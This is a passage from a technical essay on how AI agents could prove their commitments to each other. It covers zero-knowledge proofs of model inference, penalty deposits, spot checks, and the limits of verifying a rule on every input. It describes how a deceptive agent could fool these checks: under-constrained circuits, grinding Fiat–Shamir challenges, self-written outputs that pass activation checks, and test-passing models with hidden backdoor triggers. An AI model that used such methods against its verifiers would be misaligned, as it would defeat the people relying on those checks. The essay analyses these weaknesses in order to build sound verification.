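G controls whether A's data reach B, but not what A does with B's data afterwards. A can resell them, publish them or pass them to B's competitors, and everything A proved will still be true.

This can destroy the case for sharing. Let *d* be the loss that resale causes B, and suppose A always resells what it receives. B's payoff falls from 2 to 2 − *d* if both share, and from −1 to −1 − *d* if only B shares. With probability *q* that A's claim is true, B should share only if

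*q*(2 − *d*) + (1 − *q*)(−1 − *d*) ≥ 0, which rearranges to *q* ≥ (1 + *d*) / 3.

If *d* is 0, this gives the earlier threshold of one third. If *d* is 1, B must be at least two-thirds sure that G will release A's data. If *d* is more than 2, B should withhold even when it is certain of this.

Chan and colleagues suggest certifying that an agent follows a protocol for deleting sensitive information from its context and memory after use. This would cover the agent's own copies, but not copies its owner made elsewhere. They also propose linking an agent to a legally responsible person or company, perhaps through an intermediary that reveals the name only when it is needed for legal action. If B could show that the leaked copy came from A, it would then know whom to sue. B could also keep its data in an enclave and let A's model use the data only there, which would extend the controlled channel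 but limit what A can do with the data.

A program's inputs can also be outside the channel. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes two cars at an intersection that follow a shared random signal. When the signal tells one car to proceed with caution and the other to stop, the cautious car gets a payoff of 6 but would get 7 by driving fast. The cars could inspect each other's programs and confirm that both obey the signal. An owner who altered a car so that it misread "caution" as "fast" would still gain 1, possibly without changing the program. A has a similar opportunity if G learns about B's move through a connection that A controls.

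### Proofs against penalties

Where proofs can't cover something, B can rely on penalties. Sun and colleagues compare commitments enforced by cryptographic proofs with "optimistic" ones, where others monitor the parties and penalise those who defect. Most systems in use in 2023 were optimistic because proofs took so much computation. Proof methods then could handle networks about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with an overhead of 10 to 20 times the normal running time.

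Suppose A puts down a deposit *F* and loses it if caught cheating, and a cheater is caught with probability *δ*. In the dataset game, A gains an extra 1 by withholding while B shares, so the penalty deters A if *δF* ≥ 1. With a 50% chance of detection, a deposit of 2 is enough.

Sun and colleagues argue that this approach fails to deter cheating when payoffs have a fat tail, meaning that a few rare opportunities are worth far more than the rest. Suppose detection is certain and A deposits 10 units. Cheating would gain A 1,000 units in one of every 1,000 exchanges and 1 unit in each of the others. The average gain is about 2 units, far below the deposit, but A can cheat only in the valuable exchange, for a net gain of 990. To prevent this, the deposit must match the largest gain that could arise, which may be unknown in advance.

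Their example is an April 2023 incident on the Ethereum blockchain. According to Flashbots' *Post mortem* (2023), the operator of a validator took about $20 million from trading bots. Validators take turns proposing the next block of transactions. Relays pass them blocks that others have assembled, and reveal the contents only after the validator has signed the block's header. According to a CoinDesk report relayed in UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in $25M Ethereum case* (2026), two brothers who ran a validator placed eight bait transactions to attract bots that buy ahead of large orders. When a relay offered them a block containing the bots' trades, they signed a header with two fields set to zero, which made it invalid. The relay did not check the fields and revealed the block. The brothers then built their own block, which kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait with sales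 of the same tokens. The bots lost about $25 million by this account, and the validator's penalty was about 1 ether, worth under $2,000 at the time.

The criminal case did not lead to a penalty either. After a jury failed to reach a verdict in 2025, a federal judge acquitted the brothers in November 2026 because prosecutors had not proved a material false statement. Protos' *Code is Law* notes that the ruling concerns only whether the evidence supported the charges, and does not decide whether the conduct was moral or broke other laws.

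The case supports what Sun and colleagues say about penalties, but it also shows how a system of proofs could fail. The relay accepted a signature without checking what it covered, and checking two fields would have prevented the loss. Sun worked at Flashbots, which maintained the faulty relay software and says a patch has since fixed it.

Both approaches have advanced since 2023, as Allen and colleagues describe. In newer penalty systems, one party posts a deposit and a result, and others have a limited time to dispute it. If someone does, both sides commit to a record of every step of their computations, and a smart contract requests the state halfway through from each. If the states match, the error lies in the second half, and if not, in the first. The contract keeps halving the range until one disputed step remains, runs that step itself, and penalises the party that got it wrong. Finding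 the disputed step in a billion-step computation takes about 30 rounds.

Neural networks complicate such disputes because two machines that both run the network correctly may round numbers differently. The Verde system fixes the order of arithmetic operations so that different machines get identical results. Another system, TAO, accepts any result within a committed range for each operation.

This kind of dispute works better for A's gate than for A's model. Challengers have to recompute a result to dispute it, so they need the program and its inputs. A can publish G's code but wants to keep the model's weights private. A dispute also begins only after the event, when B may already have given away its data. A penalty can compensate B but cannot retrieve the data.

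A smart contract can release a payment only if a zero-knowledge proof of the computation verifies. Allen and colleagues cite the lending firm Qiro, which runs credit-risk models privately and posts proofs that investors can check, but they consider proof systems for large language models early-stage infrastructure. A valid proof protects B equally well whether A would gain 1 or 25 million by cheating, as long as forging the proof costs more than the gain. If the proof relies on hardware, a large enough gain could pay for an attack on the chip.

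## Zero-knowledge proofs of what a hidden program computed

When A reports that its hidden model answered "share" to B's offer, A has to prove that it knows weights that match its commitment and turn that offer into "share". The proof prevents A from misreporting what its model returned, but it covers only that offer, and A still has to tie its move to the answer.

### Three guarantees

A proof system is *complete* if an honest prover can always convince an honest verifier of a true statement. It is *sound* if a prover, whatever it tries, has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier of a false statement, which protects B. It is *zero-knowledge* if the verifier learns only that the statement is true, which protects A.

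Cryptographers test "nothing else" by asking whether B could have written the whole exchange alone. They look for a *simulator*, a program that knows the statement but not the weights and produces messages B cannot tell apart from A's. If a simulator exists, B cannot have learned anything else about the weights from A's messages. The simulator may choose B's random questions in advance, which a real cheater cannot do, so its existence does not make the system unsound.

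The words "I know" in A's statement matter because some commitments hide their contents so completely that, with the right random number, they could open to any value. Weights that match such a commitment and produce "share" therefore always exist, even if nobody could find them. Practical systems prove that the prover has the values.

*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao et al., 2025) describes a zero-knowledge proof system as three algorithms. Key generation takes the computation and produces two public keys. The prover uses one key, the public inputs and its secrets to make a proof. The verifier uses the other key to accept or reject the proof, without the secrets and usually with far less computation than the prover.

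### Committing to the weights and rounding them

A begins by committing to the weights. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) describes ZK-DeepSeek, a provable version of the DeepSeek language model, in which the provider publishes a hash of the model's parameters. Other systems use a *polynomial commitment*, which treats the table of weights as a formula and lets A later prove the formula's value at one point without revealing the rest. A commits once per version of the model, and every later proof about that version refers to the same commitment.

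A and B also agree on a *circuit*, the list of equations that a correct run of the model must satisfy. The circuit is public, so B learns the model's architecture, such as the number of layers and their widths, but not its weights.

The equations use arithmetic in a *finite field*. For a prime number *p*, the field contains the whole numbers from 0 to *p* − 1, and results past *p* − 1 wrap around to 0. If *p* is 1009, then 1000 + 20 = 11. Neural networks normally compute with fractions, so A multiplies each number by a fixed power of two and drops any remaining fraction. With a factor of 256, the weight 0.75 becomes 192.

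Multiplying two such numbers applies the factor of 256 twice, so the circuit has to divide the product by 256. A field has no operation for dividing with a remainder. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual workaround. The prover supplies a quotient *q* and a remainder *r*, and the circuit checks that the product equals 256*q* + *r* and that *r* lies between 0 and 255.

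Rounding a model's numbers to integers makes the proof much faster. Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, compared integer and floating-point arithmetic on Qwen2.5-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters and 48 layers, or "blocks". Proving the main matrix products of one block for one token (a word or part of a word) took 95 seconds with rounded integers. They estimated that the same products would take 33.9 hours in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, or about 67 days for all 48 blocks.

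Rounding also changes the model. Yoon and colleagues measured the effect in nine language models using *perplexity*, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Storing the weights in 8 bits raised perplexity by about 20% at most. Storing the *activations*, the intermediate values that pass between layers, in 8 bits raised it more than tenfold in most models, and most needed 12 or 14 bits to stay close to the original. The proof is about the rounded model, so if A acts on the original model's answer, that answer may differ from the proven one.

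### Checking a long sum with a few questions

Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, in which each entry of the result is a long sum of products. The *sum-check* protocol, which dates from the early 1990s, lets a verifier check such a sum without adding it up.

For example, A might claim that the polynomial *g*(*x*, *y*) = 2*x* + 3*xy* + 1, over the field with *p* = 1009, sums to 11 over the four combinations of 0 and 1. This is true, since the values are 1, 1, 3 and 6. B could easily check four values, but with 30 variables there would be over a billion. In sum-check, B asks one question per variable instead.

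| Step | A sends | B checks | B's random challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 11 | | |
| Round one, for *x* | 7*X* + 2 | At 0 and 1 this gives 2 + 9 = 11 | 5, so the new claim is 7 × 5 + 2 = 37 |
| Round two, for *y* | 11 + 15*Y* | At 0 and 1 this gives 11 + 26 = 37 | 7, so the new claim is 11 + 15 × 7 = 116 |
| End | | *g*(5, 7) = 10 + 105 + 1 = 116 | |

In round one, A leaves *x* as a variable *X* and sums over *y*, which gives (2*X* + 1) + (5*X* + 1) = 7*X* + 2. B picks a random number, 5, and fixes *x* at that value. In round two, A sends *g*(5, *Y*), and B fixes *y* at 7. B then evaluates *g* once, at (5, 7), a point A could not predict.

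Suppose A claims the sum is 12. A must send a formula whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 12, so it cannot send 7*X* + 2. It might send 8*X* + 2. At B's challenge of 5, this gives 42 instead of the true value, 37, so A has to defend another false claim. It could send 11 + 20*Y*, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 42. At 7 this gives 151, but *g*(5, 7) is 116, so B rejects.

A can get away with the lie only if a challenge falls on a point where the false formula and the true one agree. Two different straight lines meet at most at one point, so the chance is at most 1/1009 in each round and at most 2/1009 overall, about 0.2%. Real systems make this chance negligible by using much larger fields. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) calculate that *zkLLMPoT*, their system for proving facts about trained language models, has about 127 bits of security across the whole protocol, so a cheater's chance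 of success is roughly 1 in 2¹²⁷.

Plain sum-check is sound but does not keep the polynomial *g* secret. Suppose B knows only that *g* has the form *ax* + *bxy* + *c*. Round one then reveals that 2*a* + *b* = 7 and 2*c* = 2, and round two reveals that 5*a* + *c* = 11 and 5*b* = 15. B can solve these equations to get *a* = 2, *b* = 3 and *c* = 1.

To prevent this, A adds a random mask. Before the rounds begin, A commits to a random polynomial, say 300 + 40*x* + 500*y*, and states its sum over the same four points, which is 262 in this field. B picks a random multiplier, say 3, and the two run sum-check on *g* plus three times the mask. The combined claim is 11 + 3 × 262 = 797, and A's first message becomes 247*X* + 275. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 797, as they should, but B cannot recover 7*X* + 2 without knowing the mask. A must also protect the final value of *g*, which it can do by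 proving it in committed form.

### From one sum to a whole model

A matrix product contains a separate sum for every entry, but one random number can combine them all. ZK-DeepSeek uses this trick. Let a layer multiply activations *X* by weights *W*, and let A claim that the result is *Y*:

*X* = (1 2; 3 4), *W* = (5 6; 7 8), *Y* = (19 22; 43 50),

where a semicolon separates the rows. After A has fixed *Y*, B picks a random *z*, say 10. B multiplies the four entries of *Y* by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and adds them, which gives 54,539. If *Y* is right, the same number must come from combining *X* and *W* separately:

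(1 + 3 × 100)(5 + 6 × 10) + (2 + 4 × 100)(7 + 8 × 10) = 19,565 + 34,974 = 54,539.

If A had claimed 51 instead of 50, the first number would be 55,539. A wrong *Y* of this size can pass for at most three values of *z*.

The saving grows with the size of the matrices. Multiplying the activations for 512 tokens, *X*, by a 5,120 × 5,120 weight matrix, *W*, takes about 13.4 billion multiplications. In Wang's ZK-DeepSeek, the number of equations grows with the number of entries in *X* and *W*, here about 29 million in total, rather than with the number of multiplications.

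The combined check is a sum with one term for each column of *X*, so sum-check can prove it. A sum of 5,120 terms, padded with zeros to 8,192 = 2¹³, takes 13 rounds. At the end, B needs the value of a formula over the hidden weights at a random point. B cannot compute this, so A opens the polynomial commitment at that point and proves the value is correct.

B also needs a value for the activations that entered the layer. The layer before produced these, so B now has a new claim to check about that layer's output. Liang and colleagues' protocol works backwards in this way from the model's output to its input, which B knows. Peng and colleagues note that many systems for neural networks use sum-check because the networks already consist of layers.

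### Looking up what arithmetic cannot express

Between matrix products, a model applies functions that are hard to express using field addition and multiplication. One is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. Others involve exponentials or square roots. The usual solution is a public table of inputs and correct outputs. A proves that each input-output pair it used is in the table, without revealing which pairs it used.

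Suppose the table for ReLU contains the pairs (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the model applied the function to 1, −2 and 1. A uses (1, 1) twice and (−2, 0) once. A random multiplier merges each pair into a single number. Call the merged pairs that A used *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, the merged rows of the table *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, and the number of times A used row *j* *m*ⱼ. A commits to these values, B picks a random *α*, and A proves that

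Σ 1/(*α* − *f*ᵢ) = Σ *m*ⱼ/(*α* − *t*ⱼ).

If A includes the false pair (−2, 2), the left side contains a fraction that no choice of counts on the right can match, unless *α* happens to make the two sides equal. Liang and colleagues use this type of method, often called "logup".

A lookup table has to be fine enough for the values that pass through it. A 16-bit table has 65,536 rows. Yoon and colleagues found that one normalisation step in Qwen2.5-7B receives values between 0 and about 65,461, so neighbouring rows were almost 1 apart, and 66% of the inputs mapped to the row for zero. With tables of this size, the model's perplexity rose about 1,500-fold. Using a 24-bit table for only this type of step brought perplexity back to normal. Using 24 bits for every function would have taken far more memory and proving time, because each 24-bit table takes 64 MiB instead of 256 KiB, and proving time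 grows with table size.

*NanoZK* (2026), by a different Wang, reports no measurable loss with 16-bit tables, but the largest model tested had far fewer than 7 billion parameters. Yoon and colleagues also found 16-bit tables adequate for the small GPT-2 models. Good results on small models do not show that the same rounding will work on larger ones.

### Removing the live questions

So far, B has had to send a random challenge after each of A's messages. The *Fiat–Shamir* method generates these challenges with a hash function instead. A hashes everything it has sent and uses the result as the challenge. In the example, A would hash the claim 11 and the formula 7*X* + 2, and use the result in place of B's 5. If A changes the formula, the challenge changes too, so A still cannot know the challenge before fixing its message. The proof is then a single file that anyone can check later.

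This change lets a dishonest A try a false claim, see that the challenge is unfavourable, alter its message slightly and try again as often as it likes, without B noticing. In the field of size 1009, each attempt succeeds with a chance of about 2/1009, so A would need only about 500 attempts on average. If the chance is 1 in 2¹²⁷, A cannot feasibly make enough attempts. The hash must also cover the whole statement, including the commitment, the offer and B's nonce, so that A cannot choose any of these to suit the challenge.

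### What proofs of inference cost

Proving inference, which means running a trained model, takes far more computation than the inference itself, because the prover performs cryptographic work for every elementary step. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, put the typical overhead at 1,000 times or more, and Xue and colleagues cite benchmarks of 10,000 times or more. The 10 to 20 times that Sun and colleagues quoted in 2023 looks optimistic by comparison.

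Published times come from different models, amounts of text, and hardware, and the proofs cover different amounts of the computation. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) collects figures for two earlier systems, which the table lists with newer measurements. The zkLLM row is historical, with figures from 2024, but Anchuri and colleagues still use its time of roughly 15 minutes as their point of comparison.

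| System | Reported by | What the time covers | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Karvonen and colleagues | One pass through LLaMA-2-13B, on an A100 graphics processor | 803 s, plus 986 s to commit |
| A general compiler by Chen and colleagues (2025) | Karvonen and colleagues | One token from LLaMA-2-7B | 2,646 s |
| DeepProve | Yoon and colleagues | GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) on a short input | 103 to 105 s |
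| DeepProve | Yoon and colleagues | Matrix products in one of 48 blocks of Qwen2.5-14B, one token | 95 s |
| NanoZK | Wang | One small block of width 128, on one processor without a graphics card | 94 s |
| zkLLMPoT | Liang and colleagues | Main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model, 512 tokens, on an A100 | 131 s |

Yoon and colleagues' GPT-2 run made 0.823 million table lookups for exponentials and GeLU, a smooth variant of ReLU. GPT-2 Small evaluates GeLU 36,864 times per token, so the input cannot have been much longer than 20 tokens. Their Qwen2.5-14B figure, scaled to all 48 blocks, would be about 76 minutes for a single token, excluding the non-linear steps. They did not prove the whole model, because current protocols need too much memory at that size.

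Wang's NanoZK proves each layer separately and links the proofs with a chain of hashes, so that several machines can work in parallel. Wang measured only blocks much smaller than those of GPT-2 Small, whose width is 768. For the full model, Wang projects 68 seconds per block on one graphics processor, or about 14 minutes for all 12 blocks, and perhaps 2 minutes with 12 processors. These projections are not directly comparable with DeepProve's 103 seconds, which was measured.

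The zkLLMPoT figure, which looks the fastest, is a sum of separate benchmarks of the main operations rather than the time for one complete proof. Some of the benchmarks were interpolated, and they used made-up numbers with the right dimensions. Committing to the weights took a further 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for 13 billion. Liang and colleagues also saw the same job run up to 70 times slower when others were using the graphics processor.

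Karvonen and colleagues repeat an extrapolation that, with zkLLM, a 2,000-token answer would take 23 days to commit and 18 days to prove. This is probably too pessimistic. Liang and colleagues count the commitment to the weights only once, however many proofs follow. Karvonen and colleagues also explain that, once an answer exists, a single pass over the whole text gives the model's predictions at every position, so A could write its answer first and prove one long pass. The proof would also have to cover how the program picked each token from the predictions.

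In the dataset exchange, A and B can wait, so even an hour might be acceptable. But the largest complete model that Yoon and colleagues proved was GPT-2 Large, which is tiny compared with the models behind today's agents. ZK-DeepSeek is designed for a model with 671 billion parameters. It splits every matrix into segments, proves each separately, and merges the proofs in pairs until one remains. Each segment then fits in a machine's memory, but the prover still has to do the work for all of them.

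Checking a proof takes much less time than generating it. Liang and colleagues' verifier checks a proof of 17 to 20 MiB in less than half a second for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Smaller proofs can still be slow to check. In NanoZK, all the proofs for a 12-layer model total about 83 KB, but checking the attention part of a single layer took 3.4 seconds at a width of 256, and the time grew with the width.

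### Proofs about training

Peng and colleagues distinguish proofs of inference, proofs of training and proofs of testing. A proof of training shows that a given procedure and dataset produced the model, and a proof of testing shows that the model achieved a certain score. Proofs of training require the most computation, because the circuit must include every update to the weights. Kaizen, a 2024 system, took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image classifier with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving ten thousand steps would take more than 100 days.

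zkLLMPoT ("zero-knowledge proof of training") avoids this by proving a test result rather than the training itself. The auditor chooses how to score the model, and the trainer commits to the weights. The auditor chooses the test texts only after that commitment. The trainer then proves the committed model's score on those texts, so the computation needed for the proof does not depend on how long training took. Proofs for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters took 41 to 59 seconds, again counting only the main operations.

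Because A must commit first, A can't train a model to share on only B's test offers, and the model can do well on those offers only if it does well on similar ones. B could also score the model by the probability it gives to "share". The result still covers only the offers that B tried, and Liang and colleagues warn against treating such a certificate as a broader guarantee of safety or provenance. The proof also leaves out the training data and every training step, so A could have obtained the weights in any way.

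### Proving a gate

A gate is far smaller than a language model. When A's gate G has private inputs, such as a spending limit or the key to A's dataset, A can prove that G returned "release" without revealing those inputs.

*Toward cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) describes a prototype close to this. Its circuit checks that the agent knows the secret behind its public identifier, that its plan matches a published hash, and that private attributes satisfy a rule. A separate service verifies the proof and rejects nonces it has already seen. Verifying a proof takes very little time however complicated the rule is, but generating one takes longer as the number of equations grows. The paper does not yet compare proof systems, so it does not show how much overhead a gate would add in practice.

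A rough estimate based on NanoZK's measurements is that a gate that computes two or three short hashes and makes a few comparisons might take several seconds to prove. One of NanoZK's circuits, with room for 131,072 rows of equations, takes 6.3 seconds to prove on a single processor after a one-time setup. Wang estimates that computing a standard SHA-256 hash inside a circuit takes about 25,000 equations, so the gate should fit in that space. A signature check could make the proof slower. By comparison, Wang estimates that a single circuit for all of GPT-2 Small would need more than a billion equations.

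G's logic may take less computation to prove than facts about A's file. SHA-256 needs roughly 25,000 equations for each 64-byte block of data, so proving the hash of a one-megabyte dataset takes about 400 million. Circuit designers therefore often use hash functions such as Poseidon, which need far fewer equations. The prototype uses Poseidon for the agent's identifier but SHA-256 for its plan.

Developers can write a circuit for G by hand or use a *zero-knowledge virtual machine*, such as RISC Zero, whose circuit describes a general processor. With a virtual machine, they compile G from ordinary code, and the proof shows that the processor executed it correctly. This takes more computation than using a circuit made for G, because the proof has to account for each processor instruction. But B can rely on one circuit that many people have examined, and can read G's code instead of its equations.

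The prototype uses a proof system called Groth16, which needs a *trusted setup*, a one-time procedure that uses secret random numbers. Anyone who keeps those numbers can forge proofs, so A must not run the setup alone. NanoZK's proof system does not need a trusted setup. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, and separately Wang, acknowledge that their systems would not be secure against a large quantum computer.

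### Cheaper checks with weaker guarantees

Anchuri and colleagues replace full proofs with spot checks. The server commits to every activation in its run of the model. The client picks a random output and checks that it follows from the values feeding into it and the model's weights. The client then picks one of those values at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. This cuts the server's extra work from minutes to milliseconds.

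The method traces a full path because checking isolated values did not work. Discrepancies between different models usually appeared only in the late layers, so a random check in an early layer would often pass. In experiments with image classifiers and Llama-2-7B, the path check detected substituted models, and several attempts to forge a convincing run failed.

The formal guarantee covers a server that uses a model whose behaviour differs substantially from the promised one. It might not cover a model that A had altered to change only its answer to one rare offer. The evidence that the check resists cleverer forgeries is that the attacks Anchuri and colleagues tried failed, whereas a forged sum-check proof could pass only by luck, and no strategy can improve the odds. The check also reveals activations and some weights to the client, so it is not zero-knowledge, though Anchuri and colleagues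 suggest ways to make it so.

Repeated checks make up for some of the weakness. If each check catches a cheat 20% of the time, 20 independent checks catch at least one with about 99% probability. This works for a company that answers thousands of queries and wants to keep its customers. In the dataset game, however, A needs to cheat only once, so B could ask for a deposit instead. With a 20% chance of detection, the deposit must be at least 5.

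Karvonen and colleagues check a provider's text by rerunning the model. Requiring an exact match is unreliable because the order of arithmetic varies between runs. In one experiment they cite, 1,000 runs of the same input through a large Qwen model gave 80 different outputs, although the program always chose the most likely token. In their method, Token-DiFR, the provider and verifier share the random seed used to pick tokens. More than 98% of tokens then match, and the verifier measures how far the rest are from the tokens it would have picked. With 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly separated honest providers from those that had secretly rounded the model to 4 bits.

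This requires no extra work from the provider, but the verifier needs a trusted copy of the model, which A refuses to give to B. It could work if someone they both trust held the copy.

Karvonen and colleagues also note that checks comparing only activations, including a version of their own, show that a model processed a text but not that the model wrote it. A provider can write any text, run the model over it, and report genuine activations. A could write "share" itself and pass, although its model would have written "withhold".

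### Circuits that accept false statements

The most likely flaw in a zero-knowledge proof is in the circuit. If the developer leaves out an equation, the proof system will correctly prove that A satisfied the remaining equations, which may allow a false result. Xue and colleagues note that attackers have used such gaps in deployed systems to forge transactions and bypass verification entirely.

A missing check in the division step can let A prove a false result. Suppose a model gives an offer a score of 57, and the circuit divides by 10 and drops the remainder. The true quotient is 5, with a remainder of 7. The model answers "share" only when the quotient is 8 or more, so the correct answer is "withhold". But in the field of size 1009, the equation 57 = 10*q* + *r* also holds for *q* = 8 and *r* = 986, because 80 + 986 = 1066, which wraps around to 57. If the developer forgot to make the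 circuit check that *r* is between 0 and 9, A can prove that its model answered "share".

The circuit must limit *q* as well as *r*. Otherwise, the pair *q* = 409 and *r* = 3 also satisfies the equation, since 4,093 wraps around to 57 and 3 is an allowed remainder. B cannot detect a missing check from the proof, because the proof is valid for the circuit as written.

Each check in a circuit adds to the proving time, so developers have a reason to remove the ones they don't need. Frameworks that turn models into circuits insert many checks that other equations already guarantee. Xue and colleagues built a tool to remove these redundant checks, and it cut the number of equations by 25.5% and proving time by 33.4% on average. Removing every redundant check at once can be unsafe, because two checks may each be redundant only while the other is present. Suppose a circuit does arithmetic modulo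 1,009, requires *x* + *y* = 10, and checks that both *x* and *y* lie between 0 and 10. Either range check follows from the other and the equation. Without both, a prover can use *x* = 500 and *y* = 519, which add up to 1,019 and wrap around to 10. The tool therefore removes a check only if the remaining equations still imply it.

A circuit can also be complete but encode the wrong rule. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández point out that a valid proof may then support a decision the rule's owner never intended. They also state that nobody has independently audited their prototype's circuit.

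B can reduce these risks by compiling the circuit from G's published code and checking that the verification key matches, since a key from A could belong to a different circuit. B still has to estimate how likely the circuit is to contain a mistake. In the example where B risks losing 10 and needs to be about 83% sure of A's claim, a 1 in 5 chance of an exploitable flaw would make B withhold.

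## Zero-knowledge proofs that a hidden system always obeys a rule

To prove that it cooperates conditionally, A must show that, for every possible input, it shares if it receives proof that B shares. A proof of inference covers only one input, and A cannot prove each case separately because there would be about 10⁷⁷ possible offers even if each were only 256 bits long. A would have to reason about its program as a whole and prove the result without revealing the program.

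### Why "always" is hard to prove

No method can prove this kind of rule for every program. By Rice's theorem (Henry Gordon Rice, 1953), no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program's input-output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

To see why, suppose a checker could decide whether any given program shares whenever B does. Take any program Q, and write a new program that runs Q to the end and then applies gate G's rule. The new program shares with B only if Q stops. The checker would therefore determine whether Q stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

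Rice's theorem doesn't rule out the proof A needs, because the proof covers only one program, which A can write to be easy to analyse. The theorem also doesn't apply to programs that always stop and accept finitely many inputs, since testing every input would settle the question in principle. A neural network with fixed-size inputs is such a program, but the amount of computation required is an obstacle.

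A ReLU neuron is either on, passing its value through, or off, outputting 0. Once every neuron's state is known, the network reduces to a linear formula whose largest and smallest values are easy to find. But 40 neurons can be on or off in about a trillion combinations. As Zhong and colleagues note, deciding exactly whether a network's answer is stable near an input is NP-hard, so the work probably grows exponentially in the worst case.

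FairProof, an earlier system that proves such properties of hidden networks, goes through the combinations. It was built to show that characteristics such as race or gender do not change a decision, and it handled networks with about 100 parameters. Its developers never released its preparatory step, so Zhong and colleagues used their own version to try FairProof on a network with 40 hidden neurons. That step had not finished after 12 hours.

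### Bounding a network near one input

PANDA, the system Zhong and colleagues built, avoids the combinations by accepting looser bounds. It uses an existing method, CROWN, which encloses each neuron's output between two straight lines.

Suppose an offer is a single number *x* between −1 and 3. Two hidden neurons compute ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(*x* + 2), and the model answers "share" if the second value is larger. Bounding each neuron separately gives 0 to 3 for the first and 1 to 5 for the second. These bounds allow the second value minus the first to be as low as −2, so they don't prove that the model always answers "share".

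CROWN keeps track of how both values depend on *x*. The first neuron's output never rises above the line 0.75*x* + 0.75, which joins its values at the two ends of the range. The second neuron's input is always positive, so its output is exactly *x* + 2. The difference is therefore at least

(*x* + 2) − (0.75*x* + 0.75) = 0.25*x* + 1.25,

which is never less than 1 in this range. The model answers "share" to every such offer, including those nobody has tried. In a larger network, CROWN does this layer by layer and traces each layer's bounds back to the input. Its running time grows with the square of the number of layers and the cube of their width.

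PANDA is fast because it keeps the search for these lines out of the proof. A runs CROWN privately, commits to its weights and all the lines and bounds, and proves only that the lines and bounds are valid. For the line above, comparing it with ReLU at −1 and at 3 is enough. The line meets ReLU at both points, and because ReLU never bends downwards, the line cannot fall below it in between.

Other networks use smooth S-shaped functions, for which CROWN needs an iterative search to pick a good line. Checking the line takes only four points, namely the two ends of the range and the two places where the curve is as steep as the line. If the curve rose above the line anywhere in the range, it would be above the line at one of these points. Stating which points lie inside the range would leak information about the weights, so the proof checks a condition that covers points inside and outside the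 range without revealing which are which.

Zhong and colleagues' largest networks have 2.9 million parameters and classify images of handwritten digits. On a single processor core, proving stability near one image took just under 4 minutes for the network with ReLU activations and about 5.5 minutes for those with S-shaped activations. Verification took 10 to 14 seconds. When the weights are available, CROWN alone needs less than half a second, so keeping them private made proving roughly 500 times slower and verification roughly 20 times slower than running CROWN directly.

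The software that Zhong and colleagues timed does not yet provide that privacy, because it uses versions of the underlying protocols without the zero-knowledge property. They warn against using it to protect secret weights. They expect the zero-knowledge versions to multiply the proving time by only a small constant.

The proof covers inequalities in rounded arithmetic, but Zhong and colleagues have not shown that these inequalities imply stability, even for the rounded network. They tested PANDA only on cases that CROWN had already certified. PANDA confirmed all of them, but these tests could not show whether it ever accepts a false claim. Azkaban, another system from 2026, accounts for rounding error rigorously, but its proofs are larger and take longer to make.

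### From a stable answer to a strategy

A PANDA certificate covers only the inputs near one public input, so A would need many certificates to support a claim such as "A shares whenever B shares". Suppose an offer consists of a price and a record count, and each certificate covers 1% of the range of each number. Covering all offers would then take 100 × 100 = 10,000 certificates. A certificate for one of the smallest networks takes 23 seconds, so a single core would need about 2.7 days to produce them all. With ten numbers per offer, A would need 10²⁰ certificates.

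CROWN may also fail to certify a region where the network is stable. The benchmarks included small networks that classify text. CROWN certified 54 of 100 test cases for a network that sorts medical questions by risk, and 3 of 100 for one that detects machine-written text. Some of the uncertified claims may be false, but A cannot use CROWN to determine which.

Language models raise further problems, and their size alone makes such proofs impractical. If proving time grew as fast as CROWN's running time, a plain network with 40 layers of 5,120 neurons, dimensions typical of a 13-billion-parameter language model, would need about a month for one certificate. Language models also multiply activations by one another, which PANDA's checks do not cover. Finally, numerical closeness is a poor guide to meaning. "I will share" and "I will not share" differ by one word but mean opposite things, while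 two polite versions of the same offer may share almost no words.

Stability is also the wrong property to prove around a valid message, which is the input that matters most. If B's message carries a valid digital signature, changing one character makes the signature invalid, and A's agent should then withhold. A certificate that the model answers "share" to everything near the valid message would show that it also shares when the signature is invalid. Conditional cooperation needs a sharp boundary between valid and invalid evidence, which a few lines of ordinary code can provide much more easily than a neural network.

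### Why testing cannot fill the gap

If A cannot prove how its model behaves on every input, B might settle for a large number of tests. If the agent passes 1,000 randomly drawn test offers, B can be 95% confident that it would fail on fewer than about 0.3% of similar offers. But the agent may still treat the real offer differently.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that whoever trains a model can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find. The trainer keeps a secret key, and with it can alter any input slightly so that the model's answer changes. They proved two versions:

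- **From the outside.** For any model, a trainer can build a backdoored version such that somebody who can query both models cannot feasibly find even one input where they differ. This assumes that secure digital signatures exist.
- **From the inside.** For two particular ways of training simple networks, the backdoor stays hidden even from somebody who has all the weights and the training data. No efficient method can guess better than chance whether such a network has a backdoor.

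Both versions assume observers with realistic computing power. They also assume that the attacker controls training, as is normal between A and B, since A's owner trains or configures A's model. A could train a model that shares on every test, prove a perfect score in zero knowledge, and add the trigger to the input during the real exchange. The score would be true, and more tests would not help B. The inside version has not been proved for language models trained in the usual way, but B sees A's model only from the outside.

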